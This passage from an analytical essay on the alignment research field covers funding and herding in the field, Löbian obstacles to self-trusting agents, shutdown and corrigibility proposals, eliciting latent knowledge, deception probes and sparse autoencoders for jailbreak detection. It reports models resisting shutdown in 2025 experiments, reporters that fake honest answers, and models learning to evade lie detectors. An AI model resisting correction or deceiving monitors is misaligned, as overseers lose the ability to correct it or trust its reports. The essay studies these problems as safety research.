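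A comment on Ngo's post describes a group that turned such work down. In early 2023, members of the research group ACS discussed ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write down their thoughts. They decided not to publish because the ideas would make AI more capable, and went back to the theory of agents composed of other agents. ACS then had trouble keeping people and getting funding. The commenter may be right that the group could have grown if it had pursued the other ideas, although funders could also have been unconvinced by the theory.

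The same commenter doubts that many people knowingly trade safety for money, and thinks they more often come to believe that the well-paid work is helpful. Another replied that they could probably earn ten times as much by making AI more capable and had no intention of doing so, so incentives clearly don't sway everyone. But if pay gradually changes what people sincerely believe, asking them for their reasons won't reveal its influence.

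### An option that Christiano's framing left out

Ngo also thinks that researchers overlooked a good theoretical option because of how Christiano described the choice. Christiano contrasted work on AI built using known methods with the view that safe AI requires a much deeper understanding of intelligence. As Ngo reads them, both Christiano and MIRI saw that understanding mainly as a way to build a different, safer kind of AI from scratch. In his reading, neither seriously considered that companies might build AGI out of neural networks without understanding intelligence, and that other researchers might then use a theory of agency to align it. That possibility is why Ngo is interested in agent foundations today.

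He traces the gap to the idea that people first build an AI and then align it. In practice, developers train a model in many stages and could apply a theory at any of them. People also often misread "prosaic" as describing the alignment methods, which widened the gap.

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review supports Ngo's reading, since its advisers doubted that MIRI's research would help if deep learning soon led to transformative AI. Someone who reasoned this way would have dropped agent foundations as soon as deep learning became the leading approach, without asking whether the theory could apply to neural networks. If they had asked, they might have decided that it couldn't, since MIRI's results about idealised provers and oracles are hard to connect to a language model. Ngo has found a real gap in the argument, but he hasn't shown that a theory of agency can apply to neural networks. Christiano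 himself went back to theory despite the framing, although his later work is more about networks than agents.

### Following others, and MIRI's retreat

Newcomers usually can't evaluate a whole field, so they rely on mentors, funders and training programmes. The evidence that they do so too much is weak. Some experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* named a lack of independent thought among the community's mistakes, but the interviewer found no consensus on what the mistakes were. Training programmes can also concentrate a field without changing anyone's mind. If most mentors run experiments, most places will be for experimental work, and an applicant who prefers theory may take one because it is their only offer.

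A theorist whom MIRI had once supported wrote, in reply to Wentworth, that when the institute more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. MIRI's extreme pessimism also discouraged people because, if MIRI was right, everyone was doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it was wrong and work on something else.

At least one commenter has made the first of these inferences in a forum discussion, arguing that MIRI was the first to fund this kind of research, still had money and had decided not to spend it that way, so its judgment should count against other less popular approaches. Their opponent agreed that MIRI's own past work probably wouldn't yield much, but remained optimistic about natural abstractions and singular learning theory, which address different questions.

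MIRI's judgment deserves some weight, since few people had spent longer on the problem. But it didn't apply to all theoretical work. Nate Soares had written off only the programme that began in 2017, and MIRI later left alignment research mainly for lack of time. Sabien, the MIRI employee who called the agent-foundations team a slam dunk, says many of the team's ideas have become foundational to discussions of agency. Anyone who gave up on theory because of MIRI's failure was partly relying on a misunderstanding, and if many people did so independently, their agreement added no evidence against theory.

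The retreat came too late to have caused the move to experiments, but it may have discouraged people from taking up theory later. Nobody knows how many, because the surveys of researchers haven't included a question about it.

### What researchers say they believe

The most useful survey comes from AE Studio. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports responses from about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through posts on the forum LessWrong. Respondents rated how promising they found various research directions. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed with various statements and how much they thought the alignment community agreed.

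They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability. They were less enthusiastic about other work on current models, such as fine-tuning and removing deception, less still about having AI solve alignment, and least about theory, including corrigibility and provably safe designs. They also predicted this ranking accurately. So in 2024, few of these researchers seem to have been running experiments while wishing the field would do theory instead.

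However, when asked whether current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, respondents most often chose "somewhat disagree". They also generally disagreed that current research covered the range of plausible approaches well. Like Kitcher's chemists, each person can consistently think that interpretability is the most promising approach and that too many people are working on it. The survey covered which directions were promising, but not where one more researcher would help most. It also didn't establish what was missing, and the respondents who wanted better coverage may not have wanted more agent foundations.

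Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is faster, easier to measure and more prestigious. They call these approaches "something of a local optimum", meaning they look better than nearby alternatives but may not be the best overall. This is their interpretation, since the survey didn't ask people why they preferred one direction to another. AE Studio has a stake in the answer, because it pursues neglected approaches and says its own approaches would probably count as theory.

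The sample is also imperfect. About 40% of respondents had been involved in alignment for at least two years, and 18% helped lead an organisation. Some respondents chose to name their employers, which included OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google DeepMind or MIRI. One reader who abandoned the survey partway through expected it to attract junior people with time to spare. The company replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work.

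Most of the survey's respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought most their colleagues did. If some people chose quick experiments because they thought everyone agreed that time was short, they were following a consensus that didn't exist. The survey can't show whether anyone did this, but it shows that researchers can misjudge each other's opinions on a question that affects what they should work on.

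The experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* at about the same time were also most excited about interpretability, evaluations and governance work. When they were asked about the community's mistakes, one of the most common themes was too much reliance on theoretical arguments. They may have meant arguments about AI risk as much as agent foundations research. Many respondents criticised MIRI, but nobody there was available for an interview.

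A 2026 poll is newer but less informative about researchers. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports the views of a panel of 14 researchers and 1,444 votes from forum readers across 15 questions. CaML is a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. Of the readers who voted on whether "Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools", 84% agreed. The panel was split, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. Some panellists thought the answer would depend on how strongly training pushed a model to hide things.

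This suggests that many people who follow alignment doubt that its most popular approach will work when they most need it to. But the voters didn't have to be researchers, and one reader counted about five of the 14 panellists as working mainly on animals or the possible sentience of AI. Someone could also agree with the statement and still think interpretability was the best option available. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* also included a statement closer to the question of theory, which was that understanding how language models learn, for example through singular learning theory, is "underrated relative to work on instilling specific behaviors". Even people who strongly agreed might have had no interest in idealised agents.

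### What the evidence can separate

The surveys can't identify the cause of the concentration, because every explanation predicts similar answers. Researchers would rate experiments highly if they had followed good evidence, if everyone who disagreed had left, or if working at an AI company had gradually changed their minds. They would also do so in an information cascade, since people in one sincerely believe that the popular option is better. Researchers predicted their colleagues' views accurately, but this counts against only the kind of conformity in which people hide their real opinions to fit in.

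Christiano and others argued for working on machine learning when it was unpopular and before it paid well, and language models then developed roughly as they had expected. Given this order of events, evidence is the best explanation of why researchers began moving to empirical work. Company money arrived later, in large amounts, and went to research that also improved products. It probably explains much of the subsequent growth, especially in post-training. It explains less well how many people work on interpretability, where the link to revenue was usually less obvious.

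Selection is harder to date because it could have operated throughout. It would also look much like a field responding to evidence, since Alice leaves for a good reason. Whether her departure harms the field depends on whether someone else would have made progress if funders had supported hard problems for longer. Imitation surely happens too, and some people deferred to MIRI's verdict, but no one has shown that it changed the field's overall balance.

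Theory's tiny share of the field doesn't show why researchers chose empirical work either. Theory could fall to 2% without any herding, dropouts or company money if nearly all alignment researchers think experiments are somewhat better and each chooses the option they think is better, as Kitcher's chemists did.

Premise 2, that the concentration came from more than evidence, is still probably true of the present because of selection and company incentives, neither of which requires herding. The early field had selection too. The clearest difference between the periods is money, which explains little about the early years but now pays for much of the field's work.

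## Theoretical questions with few people working on them

Theorists still study how an AI could change itself without losing its goals, what would make it accept correction, and how people could find out what it knows when they can't check its answers. Few people work on the theory of any of these questions, but that doesn't show whether more people should.

### Changing itself without losing its goals

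An AI that can rewrite its own code, or build a more capable successor, could undo any safety property its designers gave it. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, such as the successor's goals and way of reasoning, because it can't predict everything a much more capable system will do. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on this problem, which they called Vingean reflection after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

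Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave the problem a mathematical form in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, so that their goals repeat like tiles on a floor. The simplest version acts only if it can prove that the action is safe, but this rule stops it from approving a successor that follows the same rule.

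The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". T can express this statement about itself, because it can represent proofs as numbers. It would be natural for T to accept that whatever it proves is true, or □P → P for every P. But Löb showed that:

If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

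So T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if it already proves P. When P is "0 = 1", this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then P". Suppose T proves □P → P.

1. T can show that if it proves L, it also proves that it proves L.
2. L and "T proves L" together imply P, so T can show that if it proves L, it proves P.
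3. By the assumption, P is then true. T has now shown that if it proves L, then P.
4. But that is what L says, so T has proved L. It can verify that it has done so, and P follows.

Now suppose an agent wants to build a successor, and both of them use T.

1. The agent will build the successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe.
2. The successor will take an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe.
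3. The agent can't foresee the successor's actions, but it knows that if the successor takes some action b, T proves "b is safe".
4. To conclude that b really is safe, the agent needs "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe", for every b the successor might take.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe.

The agent could therefore approve the successor only by working out in advance that every action the successor might take is safe, which would mean doing the successor's thinking for it. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, also affects an agent that just wants to keep running, because its later self will use T too.

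Adding an axiom helps for only a limited number of generations. An agent that uses T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true can trust a successor that uses T, but that successor can only trust one that uses a still weaker system. An agent that starts with five layers of this assumption can approve five generations, each with weaker mathematics than the one before.

#### Ways around the obstacle

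In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver discusses a blunt solution in which the second agent looks for proofs but never acts. The first agent checks each proof, so it never has to trust the second agent's judgment in general. This works, but the second agent can only assist with research, not take over as a successor. Weaver also describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which an endless series of agents act independently. Each agent can justify switching on the next, and their mathematical power never falls below a chosen level. So the obstacle doesn't rule out every chain of proof-based agents, although the successors have to be built to a special pattern.

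*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. The agents it describes know only true things but, much like people, don't always know whether they know something. However, a program that looks for proofs in arithmetic meets all the conditions of Löb's theorem, so it would need a different standard of knowledge to benefit from this change.

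Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other. Suppose two copies of a program each cooperate if they find a proof, no longer than some limit, that the other will cooperate. If there is a short enough proof that both cooperate, both copies will find it and cooperate. The copies can prove this conditional statement in advance, and Löb's theorem then gives them a proof that both cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version for proofs of limited length. This works because a proof of cooperation causes the cooperation, whereas proving that a successor's action is safe doesn't make it safe.

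Another response is to stop asking for proof. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard argued that an agent's proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because the agent has to assume probabilities for different environments and for the reliability of its own memory. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that requires only 99.9% confidence might therefore avoid the obstacle, but it would need sensible probabilities for mathematical statements, including statements about its own reasoning.

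Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, provides such probabilities. The usual test of whether someone's probabilities make sense is whether a bookmaker could offer them a set of bets that they would accept and be certain to lose money on. The bookmaker knows every logical consequence of the person's beliefs, so nobody with limited time to think could pass. For example, anyone who has factored a large number can win money from someone who hasn't.

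Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an easier test. It uses an imaginary market in contracts that each pay $1 if a particular mathematical statement is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. The traders are computer programs that have to run reasonably fast. The prices pass if no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if no fast program can find a pattern in the far digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" should settle near 10 cents until someone computes the digit. Their paper gives a procedure for setting prices that pass this test.

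The market also sets prices for statements about its own future prices. Roughly, if the market establishes that a statement's price will later be above 90 cents, it prices the statement at about 90 cents or more today. This is a probabilistic form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for an agent that demands proof. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and the procedure is far too slow to use and doesn't specify how to act.

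#### Trust without proof

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) is about how such an agent should act. In the paper, an agent trusts another, which may be its own later self, if it wouldn't want to modify the other when given the chance. The paper looks for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected value would not modify itself.

Some well-known theories of rational choice fail this test. In a standard thought experiment, someone who can predict an agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that would pay on heads is worth $45 on average (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10). After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, and most agents would refuse. An agent that foresaw this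 would want to rewrite itself as one that pays. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009), an agent does whatever it would have committed to beforehand, so it pays and has no need to rewrite itself.

In Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem, the agent chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. They assume that payoffs depend only on what an agent does, not how it is built. For any plan that involves self-modification, some other plan therefore produces the same behaviour without it and pays the same, so the agent never gains by modifying itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent has decided everything in advance and has no later decision to trust.

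A more realistic agent makes each choice as it arises, but it may coordinate badly with itself. Suppose it will twice choose between pressing a red button and a green one, and won't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, the expected value of pressing red is $4 and that of pressing green is $2, so it may press red twice. This agent would gain by modifying itself, and any theorem about self-trust has to exclude such cases.

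In Demski and colleagues' strongest theorem, the agent doesn't know what it will choose later, only that the choice will come from the same decision rule. This is close to the abstract trust that Vingean reflection requires, but the assumptions are severe. A self-modification can change only one response and can't trigger further modifications. The agent must also value its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the best action. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

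Demski and colleagues would like to combine this theory with logical induction, but that creates new problems. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that stuck to its early commitments might do something absurd. The inductor also can't assign probabilities to complete descriptions of its own beliefs, because these are much larger than any statement it has considered so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a way around the size problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would give a better theorem, though they describe even that result as "still woefully unrealistic".

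Researchers can learn little about the Löbian obstacle from experiments on current models, because language models don't look for proofs before they act. But models already influence their successors. Arb Research notes that newer models learn partly from what older models wrote, so problems can pass from one generation to the next. Some researchers are building tools to track the resulting drift in behaviour. These tools can show whether a model stayed honest through several rounds of retraining, but not whether a system that understood its own honesty, and could remove it, would choose to keep it.

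### Accepting correction

An AI may also have to let other people change or stop it. In 2015 Soares and colleagues tried to make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button by adding a correction, f(a), to its score for shutting down. A little algebra shows why this went wrong. If W is the work score, S is the shutdown score and p is the chance of a press after action a, the agent's expected score is:

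(1 − p) × E[W | no press, a] + p × (E[S | press, a] + f(a))

Since f(a) is E[W | no press, a] − E[S | press, a], the expression simplifies to E[W | no press, a]. The chance of a press drops out, as Soares and colleagues wanted, but so does everything that happens after a press. The second omission explains both of the rule's failures: the agent has no incentive to make its successors obey the button, and it is willing to let a coin toss press it.

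#### Deferring to someone who knows better

"The Off-Switch Game", by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, gives the agent a different reason to leave the button alone. The robot's goal is to do what its human wants, but it isn't sure what that is. It can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either approve it or switch the robot off.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 points to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth -10. Acting immediately is worth 2 points on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the robot waits and the human knows which case applies, the human will approve the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 6 points on average. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's decision is useful to it.

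This incentive weakens as the robot learns more. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting if e is below 40%. But if the robot is 95% sure that its action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e. It will then ignore any human who is wrong more than 5% of the time, even if its confidence is mistaken.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that a robot might refuse to defer even if it is uncertain what people want. One reason is that it might not value learning. The standard argument that free information is worth having applies to agents that maximise expected value and update their beliefs in the usual way. A robot that handled risk differently might prefer to act before hearing from anyone. Neth also points out that a robot could value learning but doubt that deferring to people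 would teach it their real preferences. A robot that thinks people press off switches in a panic would learn very little about their preferences from a press.

#### Ignoring the time of shutdown

Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they shut down at the same time. Such an agent prefers earning 5 coins to earning 3 before a noon shutdown, but it has no preference between shutting down at noon and shutting down at midnight. The proposal doesn't require the agent to learn anything from the human.

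Thornley wants the agent's lack of preference to be a gap, in which it ranks neither option above the other and adding a coin to one of them doesn't change that. Indifference wouldn't work. An agent that was indifferent between 3 coins at noon and 8 at midnight, and also between 5 at noon and 8 at midnight, would have to be indifferent between 3 and 5 coins at noon, so it would have no reason to do any work. An ordinary utility function can't represent a preference gap, because it gives every outcome a number and any two numbers can be compared.

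In 2025 Thornley argued that, under some further conditions, such an agent will maximise expected value while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is. Suppose it will earn 3 coins if it shuts down at noon and 10 if it shuts down at midnight, and both are equally likely. For 1 coin, it can interfere with the button and cut the chance of a noon shutdown to 10%. An ordinary agent would pay, because its expected earnings would rise from 6.5 coins to 8.3. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Interfering would leave it with 2 coins instead of 3 at noon, and 9 instead of 10 at midnight, so it does not interfere.

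This is a cleaner solution than adding a correction to the shutdown score, but a theorem about agents with these preferences doesn't show how to train a large model to have them. Cullen and colleagues have trained only small agents in a grid world to have them. Thorstad's worry that such agents would give up useful work also remains. Shutdown is only one kind of correction, and people might also want to change an AI's goals and let it keep running. Arb Research lists a newer proposal that uses preference gaps to discourage AIs from copying themselves, and a post by Max Harms about serious flaws in CAST, his own approach to corrigibility.

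Demski and colleagues describe corrigibility more broadly, as an AI's trust in people. Such an AI wouldn't want to prevent people from modifying it, encourage them to modify it, or manipulate them in any other way. This covers changes to its goals as well as shutdown. They haven't proved that any realistic agent would have this kind of trust.

#### What the shutdown experiments add

The models in the 2025 shutdown experiments didn't behave much like agents with fixed utility functions. Google DeepMind's team got Gemini to comply every time just by clarifying its instructions, but rewording an instruction wouldn't change the utility function of the agent in "Corrigibility".

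The results fit the off-switch game rather better. If Gemini was trying to do what people wanted, it could have misread ambiguous instructions as a request to finish the maths, and clearer instructions would have corrected this. DeepMind's explanation is similar. But Gemini also often suspected that the shutdown notice was a trick, which is the kind of doubt Neth describes. A model that is trying to obey can still resist if it doesn't believe the order reflects what people want.

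These experiments don't show what a model would do if it cared much more about its task or thought nobody would notice interference. They also didn't test Thornley's condition. To test it, experimenters could give a model ways to raise or lower the chance of a shutdown that would slightly hurt its work, and see whether it ever uses them. They could vary the probabilities and the amount of harm to its work, and then check whether a model trained to ignore shutdown times still ignores them in unfamiliar tasks.

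### Finding out what a model knows

Eliciting latent knowledge became a formal research problem in December 2021, when Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published a report on it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI controls the locks, doors and robot arms, and people can only watch through a camera. They train the AI by rewarding plans that end with the diamond still visible on camera.

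When a thief arrives, the AI can keep him out, or it can let him take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. Both plans earn the full reward. If the AI is good at predicting what its plans will do, it must internally distinguish the two cases, even though the video looks the same.

An obvious solution is to train a "reporter", an extra component that reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People provide the answers in cases they can check, and hope that the reporter will also be honest in cases they can't. But training could produce either an honest reporter, which reports what the AI knows about the diamond, or one that uses the AI's knowledge to predict what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

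| What happens | Honest reporter | Reporter that predicts human belief | Answer people give in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI keeps the thief out | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| The thief takes the diamond and the camera shows an empty stand | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The thief takes the diamond and the camera shows a photograph | Gone | Still there | None, or wrongly "still there" |

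In the first two rows, both reporters give the right answer every time, so training can't distinguish them. If people mislabel some cases like the last one, training favours the reporter that predicts human beliefs. With 10 such mistakes among 1,000 labels, it matches all 1,000, while the honest reporter matches only 990.

Better cameras and more careful labelling would catch more tricks, but a reporter can learn to predict the beliefs of careful people too. Preferring the simpler reporter might not work either. A capable AI may already have a good model of people, which would make it simpler for the reporter to predict what they believe. The honest reporter has to translate the AI's concepts into human ones, which could be harder if the AI thinks about the world very differently.

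ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. Its researchers would propose one, try to describe an AI that would defeat it, and revise the method. They also held a prize contest for other people's ideas. No proposal solved the problem in the worst case, so this question has no result comparable to logical induction. The best result so far is a precise account of why ordinary training isn't enough, with many examples of proposed solutions that fail.

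#### ARC's later programme

ARC then tried to avoid having to build an honest reporter. Its researchers now look for heuristic explanations, which account for a network's behaviour less strictly than a proof would. In the diamond example, the explanation would be that the camera normally shows a diamond because light from the real one reaches the lens. If the AI shows the camera a photograph instead, the image still shows a diamond but the usual explanation no longer holds, so the system raises an alarm. This method, called mechanistic anomaly detection, doesn't in principle require anyone to translate the AI's concept of a diamond.

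The same kind of explanation might help with ARC's other aim, finding dangerous outputs too rare to turn up in tests. If a network does something terrible on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it.

All this assumes that explanations exist. Eric Neyman of ARC turned that assumption into a mathematical conjecture in 2025. For example, a circuit might scramble 30-bit strings so that no two inputs give the same output. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit mixes the bits thoroughly, about 1,000 of those inputs should also give outputs ending in ten zeros. If none do, the result is far too unlikely to be luck, so something about the circuit's structure should explain it.

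The conjecture is that every circuit with this strange property has an explanation short enough for a computer to check quickly, and that the same check would reject nearly all random circuits. If the conjecture is false, networks may also behave in striking ways that nobody can explain, and even if it is true, the explanation could still be hard to find. Arb Research also lists work by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson on the conjecture for wide neural networks.

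David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025) identifies serious problems with the plan's approach to finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating rare events. A network may answer a geography question correctly because of a fact about the world, so studying the network alone can't fully explain its success. An anomaly detector has to decide which changes matter. If the AI moves the diamond to a safer shelf, the explanation for the camera's view changes slightly, but the detector shouldn't raise an alarm. Telling harmless changes from harmful ones may require the human concepts that ARC hoped to avoid. Estimating how often a network will cause a disaster requires knowing what inputs it will receive, which is hard if an adversary chooses them.

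#### What experiments on current models add

Experimenters have made more progress with models whose lies they can recognise. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect deception from a language model's internal activity. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in the team's tests. The team still didn't consider this a strong enough defence against deception.

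David Johnston and colleagues tried mechanistic anomaly detection on "quirky" language models, which give systematically wrong answers in certain contexts. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every task and model. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave found that using a lie detector in training could make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending partly on the detector's accuracy.

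To test a detector, researchers need examples of models that are definitely being honest or deceptive. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that researchers don't yet have enough such examples. The missing label in the diamond example is the same problem. A probe might detect what the model believes, or what a person would believe after reading the same text. Both give the same answer in most available tests, so researchers can't tell from a high score which one the probe detects.

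### Does agent theory have anything to offer?

These questions are neglected only if another researcher would contribute more by working on them than on the popular ones. Several people doubt that one would, including one of the theorists who helped develop the field.

In a 2026 discussion of Richard Ngo's history of alignment, a theorist who found the main result about Löbian cooperation said that agent foundations has little connection to the AIs that companies are building. The theorist considers it a very enjoyable area of mathematics and philosophy, and leaves it to others to decide whether it deserves funding. This is fairly strong evidence, because people rarely play down the usefulness of their own work. But cooperation between programs that prove theorems about each other is especially far from current AI, so someone who worked on corrigibility might have judged the field differently.

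Another commenter thought intelligence is probably too complicated for the kind of simple theory that physics has. Any theory of idealised agents would then leave out too much to be useful, and it would make more sense to study human intelligence more closely. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, life before Darwin or mathematical reasoning before Turing. In his view, the best theories simplify a subject so much that hardly anyone could have imagined them beforehand. He added that a subject can look messy because it is messy or because nobody understands it yet, and that it is hard to tell which.

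Ngo is right that the apparent messiness of intelligence is weak evidence against a simple theory. He accepts that some fields have stayed messy, but he lists subjects where people found a simple theory, and he would also have to count those where people searched and didn't find one. His examples also tell us little about how to find a theory. Newton had a long record of astronomical measurements and Darwin had specimens from around the world, but theorists of self-modifying AI have nothing similar.

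Others in the discussion argued about the steam engine, which is often cited as an invention that came long before the science behind it. One person replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research on heat, but agreed that Black was more of an experimentalist than a modern theorist. If this history is a guide, theorists do best when they have something to measure. Language models now give them something to measure when they study corrigibility and latent knowledge, but not yet when they study AIs that redesign themselves.

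Successful theory could also do harm by helping someone build more capable AI, as MIRI feared when it kept most of its new results private. A commenter asked what discovery in agent foundations would help with alignment but not capabilities. Ngo thinks the field helps alignment more than capabilities, but he acknowledged that he still has to explain why. If he is wrong, hiring another theorist could do more harm than good.

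These objections don't apply equally to the three questions. Stable self-modification depends most on finding a good general theory of agents. Corrigibility needs a theory of preferences, which could be much narrower. Eliciting latent knowledge doesn't need a theory of agency, since the problem arises whenever people train a system to answer questions they can't check.

#### Which questions are neglected

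The case for adding researchers is weakest for stable self-modification. Demski and colleagues list several conjectures that a mathematician could start on immediately, but they also say that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they yield significant practical advice. The work will matter only if it matures before AIs begin choosing their own successors, and only if those AIs resemble the agents in the theorems. Someone who expects AIs to take decades to reach that point could reasonably call the question neglected, but on a timeline of a few years, the next researcher should probably work on something else, unless AI systems that prove theorems speed up the work a great deal.

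Corrigibility is the best candidate. Thornley specifies what to train for and what to measure, and experimenters have already done this with small agents in simple grid worlds. The next step is to try it on language models, which a few people could manage. A researcher who understood both the theory and the training methods could probably contribute more here than on a large evaluations team. The main reason for doubt is that some models already comply when given clear instructions. If that keeps working as models become more capable, a special theory of preferences will add much less.

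How much another researcher could add to work on latent knowledge depends on which part of the problem they choose. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers study how to monitor concepts such as deception inside models, so another person building probes would probably add little. The equivalent of at most 10 work on ARC's theory, which includes a conjecture precise enough for a mathematician to try to prove. But Matolcsi's criticisms make it less likely that even a proof would lead to a usable tool.

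A question between these two is how to tell whether a detector has found what a model believes or only what a person would believe. Answering it requires theory to specify what would count as a difference, and experiments to build cases where the model's beliefs and a person's would differ. With an answer, everyone who builds probes would know whether they can trust their tools when nobody can check the model's answers. Another researcher would probably contribute more by working on this question than by building one more detector.

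## How easily the field can change direction

Interpretability is the best recent test of premise 4, that the field's direction is hard to reverse. In 2024, the most fashionable interpretability method was the sparse autoencoder. A year later, one of the leading teams had stopped prioritizing it because simpler tools kept outperforming it.

### What sparse autoencoders do

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers. A single number in the list rarely means anything, because the network represents many more concepts than it has numbers and has to overlap them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites the list as a sum of a few features from a much longer menu, which in some experiments at Google DeepMind had about 131,000 entries:

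x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the original list, b is a constant, each d is the pattern of activity for one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. In a common version, training looks for the features that minimise:

(copying error)² + λ × (number of features in use)

The first term favours accurate copies, the second favours using few features, and λ sets the balance between them. Nobody specifies in advance which features the SAE should find. Afterwards, people or another language model read the passages where a feature is strongest and name it, for example "question mark".

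In late 2023 Anthropic researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find readable features in a tiny language model, and by May 2024 they had done the same in one of the company's commercial models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took up SAEs too, and at one point its two main goals were to scale them up and to study their basic science. If SAEs could find the concepts a model really uses, most other interpretability work would become much easier.

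Researchers mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reproduced the original activity with few features. These scores improved, but nobody knew how good a score had to be for an SAE to be useful. *EIS XIII* (2024), a blog post responding to Anthropic's May results, criticised "streetlight demos" and said nobody had yet shown that SAEs could compete with other tools for finding faults in models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) noted that surprisingly few failures had been published, and the published successes each rested on a single detailed example. Anyone choosing a research topic in 2024 therefore saw a rather one-sided record.

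### The comparison that SAEs lost

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried SAEs on a practical task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. Some requests contained jailbreaks, wording meant to trick a model into complying. They trained classifiers on the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model, using 4,046 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

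One classifier, a linear probe, used a weighted sum of all the numbers in a layer, while the others used only a few SAE features. The team expected the SAE classifiers to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. This score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5. Classifiers with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Those with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAE classifiers did worse partly because SAEs lost useful information. When the team trained a linear probe on an SAE's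 copy of the activity, its performance fell by about 0.001 on the training data but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the unfamiliar prompts.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. A question-mark feature separated harmful prompts from harmless ones very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and similar differences before the final comparison. These corrections probably helped the linear probe too, so the results slightly understate what SAEs contributed.

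Smith and colleagues said these results weren't enough on their own to justify changing direction. In hindsight, they weren't sure that even a perfect SAE would do best at this task. But other researchers had found similar problems when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found that ordinary classifiers did better than SAEs on average across many datasets. The two classifier studies aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both. Anthropic researchers, however, had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology.

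The team kept SAEs as a tool but stopped making research on them a priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

### Pragmatic interpretability

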